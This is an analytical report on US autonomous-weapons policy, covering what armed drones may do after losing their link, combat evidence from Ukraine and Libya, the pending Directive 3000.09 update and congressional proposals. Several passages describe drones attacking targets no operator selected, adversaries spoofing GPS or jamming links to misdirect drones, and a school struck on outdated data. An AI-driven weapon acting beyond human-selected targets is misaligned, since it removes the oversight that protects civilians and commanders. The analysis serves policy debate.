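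The better test is whether the software has a real choice to make. If a truck passes behind a tree for half a second on an empty road, the drone is still carrying out the operator's decision when it finds the truck again on the other side. If the truck enters a busy town and the drone picks the closest match ten minutes later, the software has made a choice that the operator never made. Neither the first edition of the directive nor the 2023 edition sets a standard for such a match.

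The risk of a mistake grows with the number of similar vehicles that the drone examines. If the selected vehicle is still among them, the expected share of correct matches is roughly:

*correct share = h ÷ (h + n × f)*

*h* is the chance that the software recognizes the selected vehicle, *f* is the chance that it mistakes a similar vehicle for it, and *n* is the number of similar vehicles. Suppose *h* is 90 percent and *f* is 5 percent. About 90 percent of matches are correct with two similar vehicles nearby, but half are correct with 18. If the selected vehicle has left the area, every match is wrong.

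Older homing missiles rarely raised this problem because they had little opportunity to search. Their field of view was narrow and their ability to loiter was limited, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2015), so launching one at a target largely determined what it would hit. The newest Switchblade 600 can fly for more than 50 minutes and loiters at 70 miles per hour, so it could cover about 58 miles while searching for a lost target.

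### Weapons that finish an operator's attack

Brian Young, who heads AeroVironment's loitering-munitions business, told Osborn (2025) that the operator of a Switchblade 600 identifies a target on video and the munition then steers by the pixels on that target, without GPS. He also said that the weapon "does need a radio link". Just Security reports that earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the connection. Both accounts can be true if the weapon needs the link only until the operator has locked the target, though Young did not make that distinction.

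AeroVironment claims more for the current version. Its product page, *Switchblade 600 Block 2*, advertises a munition that "autonomously detects and classifies" people, vehicles, aircraft and ships and keeps working despite jamming. The page calls the recognition software "automatic" in one place and "aided" in another. The accompanying datasheet from AeroVironment (2025) offers "Tap-to-Target" guidance on a tablet, which implies that a person chooses the target. But Young described processors that could find targets in an area and "do the endgame targeting for you". A future Switchblade that did this after losing its link, without an operator's selection, would be choosing new targets.

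AeroVironment's combat evidence is a secondhand estimate of total damage. A company representative quoted in Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025) said that Ukrainians had launched "tens of millions worth" of Switchblade 600s and believed they had destroyed almost $3 billion in Russian equipment. Even at the top of that range, the return would be more than 30 to 1, but the estimate doesn't include how many munitions missed. The opposing evidence is no better. A pro-Russian Telegram channel quoted in DefenseMirror's *Aerovironment Switchblade-600 Drones Downed over Ukraine* attributed one loss to GPS jamming because the hull had no visible damage, but a dead battery could also bring a drone down without visible damage.

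Accounts of Anduril's Altius conflict more sharply. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using the drones in 2024 after they lost their connections and missed targets under jamming, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in TurDef's *Ukrainian Security Service SBU Halts Altius UAVs' Operation*. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front* includes Anduril's claim that its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. In the United States, two Altius drones failed during Air Force tests in November 2025, Reuters found. DroneXL (2025) reports Anduril's claims alongside a Ukrainian statement that 96 percent of the country's million drones were made in Ukraine. That figure suggests that Western drones played a small part, but not that the Altius performed badly.

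The SBU's experience is the strongest evidence here of how the Altius performed under jamming, because the SBU used it in combat, but it doesn't show what failed. The link may have dropped before the operator could lock a target, in which case even perfect terminal guidance would not have helped. It is also possible that the drone had a lock and still missed because its guidance failed.

In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Noah Tan writes in Just Security that operators selected the final target groups on their screens. After losing the radio signal, each drone could still adjust its path, identify and prioritize targets with its camera, and explode on impact. A drone that ranks aircraft within a row selected by an operator could still count as semi-autonomous. Ranking parked aircraft would also be easier than following moving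 vehicles, because the aircraft stay together. Tan does not separate Ukrainian claims from outside confirmation or report how many drones hit something after losing their signal, so his account is better evidence of the drones' capabilities than of their performance in the operation.

### Weapons reported to choose their own targets

The main claim about Russia's V2U drone comes from Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, which said on June 9, 2025, that the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Nobody has publicly identified the manufacturer, so there are no manufacturer's claims to check. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Russia first used the drone in combat in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region.

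The wreckage supports part of the claim. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer suited to running AI, a good camera and a 128-gigabyte drive that may hold images for navigation. Calibre Defence concludes that this hardware could support autonomous attacks if Russia has trained the software well. However, the same parts would also suit a drone that only navigates and follows locked targets. Investigators also found a router with a Ukrainian SIM card, and the V2U has a mode that lets a pilot fly it by video over the mobile phone network.

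Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, described an attack by seven of them on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. He said they apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, circled and then dived. Colors painted on their wings seemed to help them recognize one another. If he is right, these drones chose targets that no person had selected. But Beskrestnov works closely with the Ukrainian military, and he inferred the drones' decisions from their movements. A person could have selected the site beforehand or watched the attack over the phone network.

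Long War Journal adds that, if the drones did choose civilian targets, their software may have mistaken them for military ones. Alternatively, Russia may have programmed the drones to attack civilian vehicles, which soldiers on both sides often use. OECD's incident record *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) collects Ukrainian news reports from that September of V2Us attacking a market without a link. These reports may describe the same attack, so they are not independent confirmation. Recovered targeting software, or recordings showing that the drones were out of contact before they chose their targets, would be much stronger evidence.

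The same information is missing in the dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2. In a 2021 report, United Nations investigators described its possible use as an autonomous weapon in Libya. According to Tan's summary, the drones identified supply convoys and retreating fighters and attacked them without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the weapon was fully autonomous and states that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full.

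A missing data connection does not show that a drone was autonomous, because a drone can also follow a truck it has locked onto without one. The answer depends on who chose the particular vehicles, which is unclear from the public summary. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, counts Libya among the places where forces used weapons "with a fully autonomous mode", but operators can fly a drone with such a mode manually for an entire war. Heller also lists Russia's Lancet, which he describes as circling an area before engaging "a preselected target". If an operator chose that individual target, the Lancet was a semi-autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms.

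CSIS reached a different conclusion about Ukraine, finding that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". It defined autonomy strictly, as the ability to pursue goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A crude drone that dives at the first van it detects would not meet that definition but would still count as autonomous under the directive.

### How well terminal guidance works under jamming

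The best-known success rates come from CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials, front-line operators and manufacturers. Operators said that most small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, succeed on only 10-15 percent of missions, while very skilled pilots reach 30-50 percent. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10-20 percent to around 70-80 percent.

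CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is true only if the starting rate was near 20 percent. From the middle of one range to the middle of the other, the improvement is fivefold. The figures do fit another of its findings, that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The average number of drones needed for one success is:

*drones per success = 1 ÷ success rate*

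At 12 percent, that is about eight drones. At 75 percent, it is one or two.

Some of the improvement would probably remain without jamming, however, because the same guidance also corrects for clumsy piloting, hills that block the radio signal, and video delays of two or three seconds that make moving vehicles hard to hit. CSIS does not say how many flights the success rates are based on or describe the jamming, and some of the people it interviewed sell these systems.

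It is also unclear which flights count. A complete attack has several steps:

*overall success = chance of reaching the area × chance of locking the target × chance of hitting after the lock*

For an overall rate of 75 percent, the three chances would have to average about 91 percent. That would be hard to achieve near a front line where both sides are jamming. If the 70 to 80 percent covers only drones that had already locked a target, the figure is more plausible but less impressive.

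More test flights also give a more precise estimate of the success rate. If 15 of 20 drones hit their targets, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 90 percent. If 150 of 200 hit, the range narrows to about 69 to 81 percent, assuming that the flights were independent and the conditions similar.

A strike counted as a success may also fail to destroy its target. Operators expect a hit within a "reasonable" radius, so a drone may reach a tank but miss its weak spot. ZIR System claims precision of roughly 90 centimeters and says its system can engage targets moving at up to 64 kilometers per hour. The VGI-9 can reportedly strike targets moving at up to 80 kilometers per hour, but none of these figures measures how often the weapons hit.

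Russian-intercepted video from a Ukrainian drone, published in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, shows the drone keeping its lock and continuing its attack after losing its signal. This is direct evidence that the basic method works, but one video cannot show how often this happens.

The test with the clearest published conditions was a 2024 company demonstration of whether a drone could keep flying its mission under jamming, not whether it could hit a target. The American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone at a Ukrainian range against seven powerful jammers operating at once, and CSIS reports that it passed. No controlled test of terminal guidance under jamming from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published with both a hit rate and a sample size.

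The technology was also still rare when CSIS studied it. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Early results may come disproportionately from the units most eager to make the new equipment work.

### The tank formation that scattered

Noah Tan describes a harder case than following one locked truck. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The operator's selection was valid at launch because it covered one particular formation.

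The operator had identified those tanks by their location and their grouping, but neither description still fits. Unless somebody has tracked each tank, the drones may have only a tank's appearance to go on, and under the directive, a type of tank does not count as a specific target group. A tank from another unit hiding in the same woods would match just as well. The swarm must therefore determine, without a person's decision, whether each tank it finds belonged to the original formation.

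Some older weapons also select individual tanks automatically. CNAS (2021) describes munitions that release smaller guided munitions over a concentrated group of targets, and each smaller munition selects one target. As long as the group stays together beneath them, each selected tank is probably one the operator meant to attack, but the operator loses that assurance once the group scatters.

The original selection may still hold if the formation contains the only tanks for miles around, as it might in open desert, because any tank the swarm found would belong to it. But if ten tanks from the formation shared the search area with two others, and the drones were equally likely to find any of them, one attack in six would begin with a tank nobody had selected. With ten others, half would. Keeping the swarm inside the original search area would limit how far it could stray, but it would not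 help the drones distinguish the formation's tanks from the others.

Attacking the wrong tank would not necessarily be illegal, because an enemy tank from another formation may also be a lawful target. But attackers must still do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty applies to the actual object attacked, so it continues until someone or something has identified that object. In his view, a commander who checked the formation 20 minutes earlier has not finished verifying a tank that a drone finds later. The International Committee of the Red Cross is stricter about timing and suggests that the operator must complete the verification before launch.

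The brigade could keep the swarm semi-autonomous by having the reconnaissance aircraft follow each tank and pass its position to the drones. An operator could also reselect each tank from a picture sent over a weak link. If jamming prevents both, the drones can attack only by selecting tanks without an operator, and the Pentagon would have to treat the swarm as an autonomous weapon.

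## Have US policy and programs kept the default since 2023?

As far as the thin public record shows, US policy and programs have kept the default. Under that default, which is the substance of the old lost-communications clause, a weapon without a link may finish an attack on a target that a person has selected but may not choose a new one. In July 2026 Just Security found no reports that the US military had fielded an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets. However, the Pentagon reveals little about which weapons its senior officials have approved or how its newest drones behave without a link. The Pentagon is also due to finish updating the written policy by September 2026, on the president's order.

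### The overdue update

The deadline comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump issued on June 5. It gave the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the secretary of defense, 90 days to "issue an update" to Directive 3000.09. The 90 days ended on September 3. As of December 4, there appeared to be no public report of a new edition, so the January 2023 text is the latest known.

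The department could have issued a new edition without publishing it, as it did in 2026 with its unclassified doctrine on choosing targets. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum within the same 90 days. Rules on how weapons behave under jamming could plausibly be secret, because an enemy who knew that a drone stops attacking when it loses its link would know to jam it.

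Nobody outside the government can enforce the deadline in court, because the memorandum expressly creates no right to do so. The 2023 edition stays in force until the department replaces or cancels it.

Once the update appears, the secretary must review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Ten years passed between the first two editions, but with annual reviews a lost-link rule could return one year and change the next. A drone that takes four years to develop might pass its first senior review and then face a different rule at its second.

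### What the memorandum could mean for a jammed drone

The memorandum does not mention lost links, jamming or target selection. It requires the new edition to follow the administration's general policy on AI in national security, under which AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House's definitions of two of those words are in tension once a drone has lost its link.

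Controllability means that people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". They can't do either when a drone is out of contact, so a strict reading favors a drone that stops attacking or has a second link. Robustness means that a system keeps performing in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which favors a drone that keeps operating when jammed. The old default is a reasonable compromise because the drone completes the attack that a person ordered and starts no other, but the memorandum does not require it.

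Another passage could support a more permissive rule. The White House wants to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American troops depend on. An enemy with a jammer can disable a drone that always holds its fire after losing its link, so someone drafting the new edition could cite this passage to argue that the drone should keep looking for targets.

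That reading is possible but strained, because the passage seems to be about software suppliers. It mentions "contractual clauses", and elsewhere the White House orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. A jammer also interferes with the radio link, not with the AI on board. The memorandum followed a February dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. According to a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Anthropic insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

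The short deadline worried Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians. An allied country might then restrict American bases or overflights. An adversary could cause such deaths, for example, by spoofing GPS signals to shift a drone's permitted attack area over a village and jamming the link so that the operator couldn't call the drone off.

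None of the letter's six questions concerns lost links. Gallego requested answers by June 26. A week after sending the letter, he had not heard back, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it fields. His argument is persuasive about malfunctions, because no commander wants a drone that attacks by mistake. It is less helpful for deciding what a drone should be designed to do under jamming, since a drone could reliably choose new targets.

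Outside experts have mostly asked the Pentagon to improve the directive's definitions. CSIS wants the term "autonomous weapon system" to cover software that assigns targets to many weapons, as well as the weapons. This could matter if a drone loses its link after software at a headquarters has picked out a truck and sent the drone the truck's coordinates. The drone would appear to be finishing an attack on a selected target, even though no person selected the truck.

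The 2023 definitions do not class that attack as semi-autonomous, because they require a human operator to select the target. But an official who examined only the drone would see a machine that flies to coordinates it has received. CSIS's proposed definition would make the software's role harder to miss. Just Security asks for clearer limits on specific target groups and for guidance on AI "agents" that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. Neither proposes restoring the lost-communications clause.

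### The targeting doctrine and the "human in the loop"

The clearest sign that military thinking is changing is the revised joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine sets out the official procedure for deciding what to attack. It is not public, but Bloomberg obtained the text and described it in a report that NDTV carried.

The doctrine calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

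A jammer would affect those two kinds of system differently, because a person needs a working link to monitor a distant drone, while a completely autonomous drone needs no link. Bloomberg's account does not cover what a monitored system should do when the monitoring stops, which the 2012 clause specified for semi-autonomous weapons.

These passages describe what the military expects in the future, not what its drones may do now. The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. Bloomberg's account doesn't suggest that the doctrine exempts any weapon from Directive 3000.09. The doctrine may still influence the directive's update, since the people revising it would have reason to accommodate weapons that the military expects to need.

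When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This reply is the closest thing to a public assurance that the default still holds.

However, the statement leaves room for exceptions because it describes only the present and does not define a critical operational decision. The term might cover launching a drone but not the drone's choice of a truck as its target an hour later. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems, which have autonomous modes, unless the department doesn't count their software as AI.

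Another official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09, people have always stayed "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Neither edition of the directive contains such a rule, but it is often misread this way.

What officials have told reporters is not a binding rule. If the three reviewers approved a drone that chooses new targets after losing its link, its makers would be complying with the directive, even though the drone's behavior would contradict those statements.

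### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Since the 2023 revision, Congress has created three requirements for the secretary to report on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes these requirements in its March 2026 summary of US policy.

| What the secretary must report | When | What it could reveal about lost links |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to Directive 3000.09, with reasons | Within 30 days | A new lost-link rule, or the removal of a safeguard |
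| Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 | A drone approved to choose new targets without a link |
| Waivers under the directive | When the department issues one | A drone of that kind that skipped senior review |

Congress required the department to explain changes to the directive in the defense act for fiscal year 2024, after the department had already deleted the lost-communications clause without giving a public reason. A similar deletion today would require an explanation. If the secretary had issued the update on the last day allowed, he would have had to notify the committees by October 3.

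These reports go to congressional committees, so the public may never see them. They could also omit the weapons most relevant here. If a manufacturer and the Pentagon both believe a drone is semi-autonomous, they would leave it out of a report on autonomous weapons. They would also leave out a drone that wrongly treats an unanswered request as permission to attack, until someone found the fault.

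In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going beyond reporting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Its draft of the next annual defense act would require autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, and to include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

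Read strictly, those requirements would forbid a drone to keep attacking without a link, because nobody could supervise it or take manual control. They could also be read to require only that supervision and manual control work while the drone has a link. This looser reading fits the rest of the bill better, since the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. If Congress wants the stricter rule, it should state what a weapon must do when its supervisor cannot reach it.

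The bill would also write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer weaken or abolish it by revising its own directive.

Another provision would create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It could fill a gap in existing accident records, which mostly describe damaged aircraft. For example, a drone might lose its link, turn toward a vehicle that nobody selected, break off only because its time limit ran out, and land undamaged. There would be no crash to investigate, but the event would belong in the database as a near miss.

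The committee assigned much of the checking to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. That ought to include enemies who jam the link. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

According to the latest available evidence, the committee's draft is not yet law. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June, and in early October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the final act as undecided. The provisions have some support in both parties. They largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its draft.

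### Has any weapon gone through senior review?

Little new information has become public since 2019, when a Defense Department spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them, which suggests that the Pentagon had not announced any approvals.

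The silence could mean that programs have kept the default and no one has asked permission to depart from it, or that reviewers have approved weapons in secret. Members of the defense committees may know which, since they receive the annual reports.

Another possibility is that the services are buying weapons that could choose their own targets but classifying them as semi-autonomous because of how they plan to use them. According to Just Security, doctrine and policy alone keep some weapons in that category. Paragraph 1.2.d.(1) of the 2023 edition allows this classification only if the weapon has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously. Without the paperwork, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply that test or the looser one in the directive's flowchart.

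A project being publicly known does not mean that reviewers have approved it either. Just Security says Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon. Early experiments do not need senior review, so the project could have reached this stage without anyone deciding what the jet skis may attack if they lose contact.

### What new drones do without a link

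Every new drone program needs a lost-link procedure, if only because engineers have to load one before a test flight. For an armed drone, the directive also requires a way to end an attack that would exceed the commander's intended limits on time and area. Technical requirements and test plans would normally describe both, but the services may restrict access to them.

The programs to watch include the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets the Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters, and Replicator, a push to field cheap drones in large numbers. According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had replaced Replicator by mid-2026, and a program called Drone Dominance was also buying drones. The CSIS account covers organization, money and software, and gives no lost-link requirements for any of these programs. This omission does not show that the programs lack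 such requirements or that the requirements permit attacks on new targets.

The 2023 definitions do show which facts would matter for an uncrewed jet. Suppose the pilot of a crewed fighter acts as its operator over a short radio link, and the link fails just before an attack:

- If the pilot had selected a particular flight of enemy aircraft, the jet could attack those aircraft as a semi-autonomous weapon.
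- If the pilot had ordered it to clear a stretch of sky of enemy fighters, the jet would have to choose which aircraft to attack. It would then be an autonomous weapon and would generally need senior review.

The useful facts are therefore which orders the software lets a pilot set before the link is lost, and whether the target in those orders can be an area or a type of aircraft.

Cheap attack drones often keep the default because they can do nothing else. According to CSIS, most uncrewed systems depend on a continuous link and fall out of the sky or drift off course when it fails. *Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent about the exceptions, stating that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole attack by itself but later that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems.

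Even without jamming, militaries have a reason to add autonomy, because drones take many people to operate. CSIS reports that a small attack drone in Ukraine typically needs three to six people for each mission, so launching 1,000 at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, up from an initial $225 million. If the Pentagon buys drones on that scale, it will have a strong incentive to let one person command many of them.

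Anduril already markets that arrangement. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as able to recognize targets and coordinate attacks as a team "under the command of a single human operator". In practice, the operator reportedly has to approve each attack. If one person commands 20 drones and the link fails, as many as 20 could be left without the approval they need to attack.

If the operator's answer does not arrive, the software can be written to abort the attack, keep tracking the target until a time limit runs out, or proceed. Only proceeding would break the default. Anduril's statement that an operator makes the final decision implies that the drones would not proceed, but Just Security does not report a test with the link cut. If a drone's hardware already allows autonomous attacks, changing its response may take only a software update, whereas a Predator would have needed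 a different way of controlling its weapons.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth began work on a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, through Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its leaders plan to reach an initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. She does not mention a change to Directive 3000.09.

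The command matters to lost-link rules mainly because of how it may buy weapons. Project Agincourt is to try out a purchasing process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review. The directive no longer names the behavior testers should look for after a loss of communications, so a team in a hurry might confirm that a drone flies home but never check whether it would attack a vehicle that no operator had selected on the way. A rapid test could still include that check, because cutting a link takes little time.

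The Army followed on October 1 with guidance that calls for "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. The phrase could mean weapons that choose their own targets, or uncrewed launchers that fire at targets chosen by soldiers. Such launchers would be compatible with the old default, so the phrase alone is not evidence that the Army has abandoned it.

### What is known from combat

Fighting since 2023 has produced much more evidence about AI that helps people find targets than about weapons that lose their communications links. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to NOTUS. Early in the war, the United States struck a girls' school by mistake, reportedly because outdated data labeled it a military facility. Bloomberg reported that the strike killed an estimated 120 children.

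The school strike illustrates a limit of the default, although neither account describes it as a lost-link failure. The default depends on the operator having chosen the right target. If an operator selects a school in error and the link then fails, a drone that completes the attack will hit the school, and nobody who notices the mistake can call it off.

The lack of any report that an American drone chose a new target without a link is only modestly reassuring, because many of the armed drones US forces have flown are Reapers, which cannot attack on their own. Some newer drones can, but over a short record there could be no such attacks just by chance. If one lost link in 1,000 led to an attack on a target no operator had selected, there would be about a 37 percent chance of seeing no such attack in 1,000 lost links.

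News of a failure can also take years to emerge. In 2014, the Washington Post reported on the four armed Predators that had vanished over Afghanistan between 2008 and 2011.

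## Should a weapon that has lost contact hold its fire?

A weapon that has lost contact should not choose new targets where civilians may be present, or where one mistaken attack could start a war. The case for letting it choose is much stronger in an open war at sea or at high altitude, where most of what it could find would be military.

"Holding fire" can mean breaking off every attack, even one an operator has ordered. It can also mean attacking only targets that people have already approved, as the 2012 clause required. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls the second rule "fail-safe" and describes two looser ones. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited lethal force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" drone may attack targets of opportunity that nobody has approved. Most of the disagreement is about whether to allow more than the fail-safe rule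 does.

### The case for holding fire

On April 17, 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, an American F-15E crew fired an AGM-130 at a suspected radar site in Serbia. An officer in the aircraft steered the weapon using video from its camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. About three seconds before impact, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing identifiable as a radar, according to an account that Scharre quotes.

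If the link had failed 15 seconds before impact, nobody could have turned the weapon away. Even a fail-safe rule would have allowed it to continue, because the crew was attacking one particular radar. The case therefore supports the stricter rule, under which a weapon that loses its link breaks off every attack. But that rule would also exclude ordinary homing missiles, which nobody can recall after launch.

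The operator's information also starts to go out of date when the link fails. A commander may look at a valley at 10:00 and correctly see only tanks, but a bus could drive in at 10:05. Scharre measures a weapon's danger partly by how long it could keep making mistakes before a person corrected it. A drone out of contact could keep making them until it lands or runs out of ammunition.

Live information doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an enemy in the same direction. He authorized them to fire, two Rangers were wounded, and a panicked radio call followed. A drone that has lost its link can make the same kind of mistake, but it cannot receive such a call.

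One mistake may also repeat across many weapons because, Scharre argues, identical weapons share the same flaws, whereas people in the same situation tend to reach different conclusions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) says a targeting algorithm can give confident but wrong answers outside the conditions in which its developers trained it. Finding such a flaw takes monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, not all of them weapons. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

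People can share a mistake too. If an outdated database labels ten schools as barracks, ten operators may each approve a strike. But if the links are working, someone who notices the error after the first strike can stop the others.

The last argument for holding fire is that a weapon could attack a military target that no commander wanted attacked. Scharre imagines an autonomous drone patrolling a disputed area in a crisis. It could correctly identify an enemy radar, attack it and start the fighting. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* similarly warns that premature use of systems that cannot grasp context could lead to inadvertent escalation. A US commission expected autonomous weapons to bring military and humanitarian benefits, but still thought their unchecked use risked "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability" (quoted by the Arms Control Association).

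Escalation matters less once two countries are already fighting, and a commander in a crisis can send the drone unarmed. But it matters again when the fighting stops. If a ceasefire begins half an hour after the link fails, nobody can send the drone an order to hold its fire.

Some organizations object to machines choosing targets even when the communications link works. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls for a ban on many such weapons, and its *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) repeats the group's warning that they could put civilians in grave danger. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of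 binding treaty* (2026). Under that proposal, a jammed drone could not seek out and attack individual soldiers, but one that attacked radars might be legal.

### The case for letting it attack

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that people can exercise judgment before launch. In his War on the Rocks article *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) imagines an air-to-air missile fired where communications do not work. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target with its own computer vision. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz argues that the commander and the operator have still exercised judgment, just as they do with the AIM-120, an existing air-to-air missile.

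US policy similarly treats human judgment as broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). *Reality of Autonomous Systems*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, compares autonomous weapons to land mines, which explode without an operator but only where somebody chose to plant them.

The mine is an awkward example because the person who plants it cannot know who will step on it later. Human Rights Watch argues that control requires both a mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A person can make the judgment before launch but cannot perform the act once the weapon is out of contact. This matters more when the situation can change a lot before impact.

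A homing missile sent at a selected target is a poor comparison for a drone that searches for targets. Scharre contrasts the American HARM missile, which flies for about four and a half minutes toward a known or likely radar, with the Israeli Harpy, which can search a wide area for radars for more than two and a half hours. If both weapons mistook civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to come across a civilian radar.

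Before launching a HARM, an operator can consider whether a particular radar is close to civilians, while a Harpy operator can consider only the general risk of attacking radars somewhere in the area. A reusable drone is even less like a homing missile such as HARM, because it could attack several wrong targets before running out of ammunition.

Horowitz's imagined missile could fall on either side of this line. If a pilot fires it at an aircraft already on radar, the comparison with the AIM-120 is fair. If the pilot fires it into a stretch of sky to attack whatever it finds, it is more like a Harpy with a short flight time. Horowitz also describes what he calls a harder case, an uncrewed jet that hunts enemy bombers and launches its own missiles. He relies on testing to show that the jet can identify bombers accurately, which is a better defense than the missile comparison.

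The most practical objection to holding fire is that it gives an enemy more reason to jam. An enemy who knows that a drone will not choose a target without a link can protect tanks by jamming the link instead of shooting the drone down. Horowitz writes that the war in Ukraine has shown why militaries need AI-enabled weapons when jamming disrupts remotely piloted ones, and he expects US forces to face unreliable communications in the Indo-Pacific. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claimed that ten drones that had lost their link used onboard AI to identify and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. His claim needs independent confirmation, but if no operator had selected the targets, a rule against choosing targets without a link would have stopped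 all ten attacks.

The fail-safe rule does not stop a drone from attacking a target that was selected before it lost contact. Letting a drone choose new targets after losing contact gives the enemy a different reason to jam it, because no operator can then notice that a "tank" is a plywood decoy or that the enemy has parked a real one beside a clinic.

### The choice for 60 drones

Suppose a force launches 100 drones, and jamming cuts off 60 of them before anyone has selected their targets. If those 60 choose their own targets and are right 90 percent of the time, 54 will attack the right target and 6 the wrong one. If they hold their fire instead, the force prevents the 6 wrong attacks but loses the 54 correct ones, and only the other 40 drones can still attack.

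The same invented figures show how much the rule encourages jamming. If operators with working links always choose correctly and every attack succeeds, jamming saves the enemy 60 targets when the drones hold their fire, but only 6 when they choose for themselves. If operators, like the drones, are right only 90 percent of the time, jamming saves no targets when the drones choose for themselves.

Whether 54 correct attacks justify 6 wrong ones depends on how much worse a mistake is than a missed opportunity. On average, letting the drones attack is better if:

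*cost of a wrong attack ÷ value of a correct attack < share correct ÷ share wrong*

| Share of choices that are correct | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | A wrong attack must cost less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 57 | 3 | 19 correct ones are worth |
| 90 percent | 54 | 6 | 9 correct ones are worth |
| 75 percent | 45 | 15 | 3 correct ones are worth |
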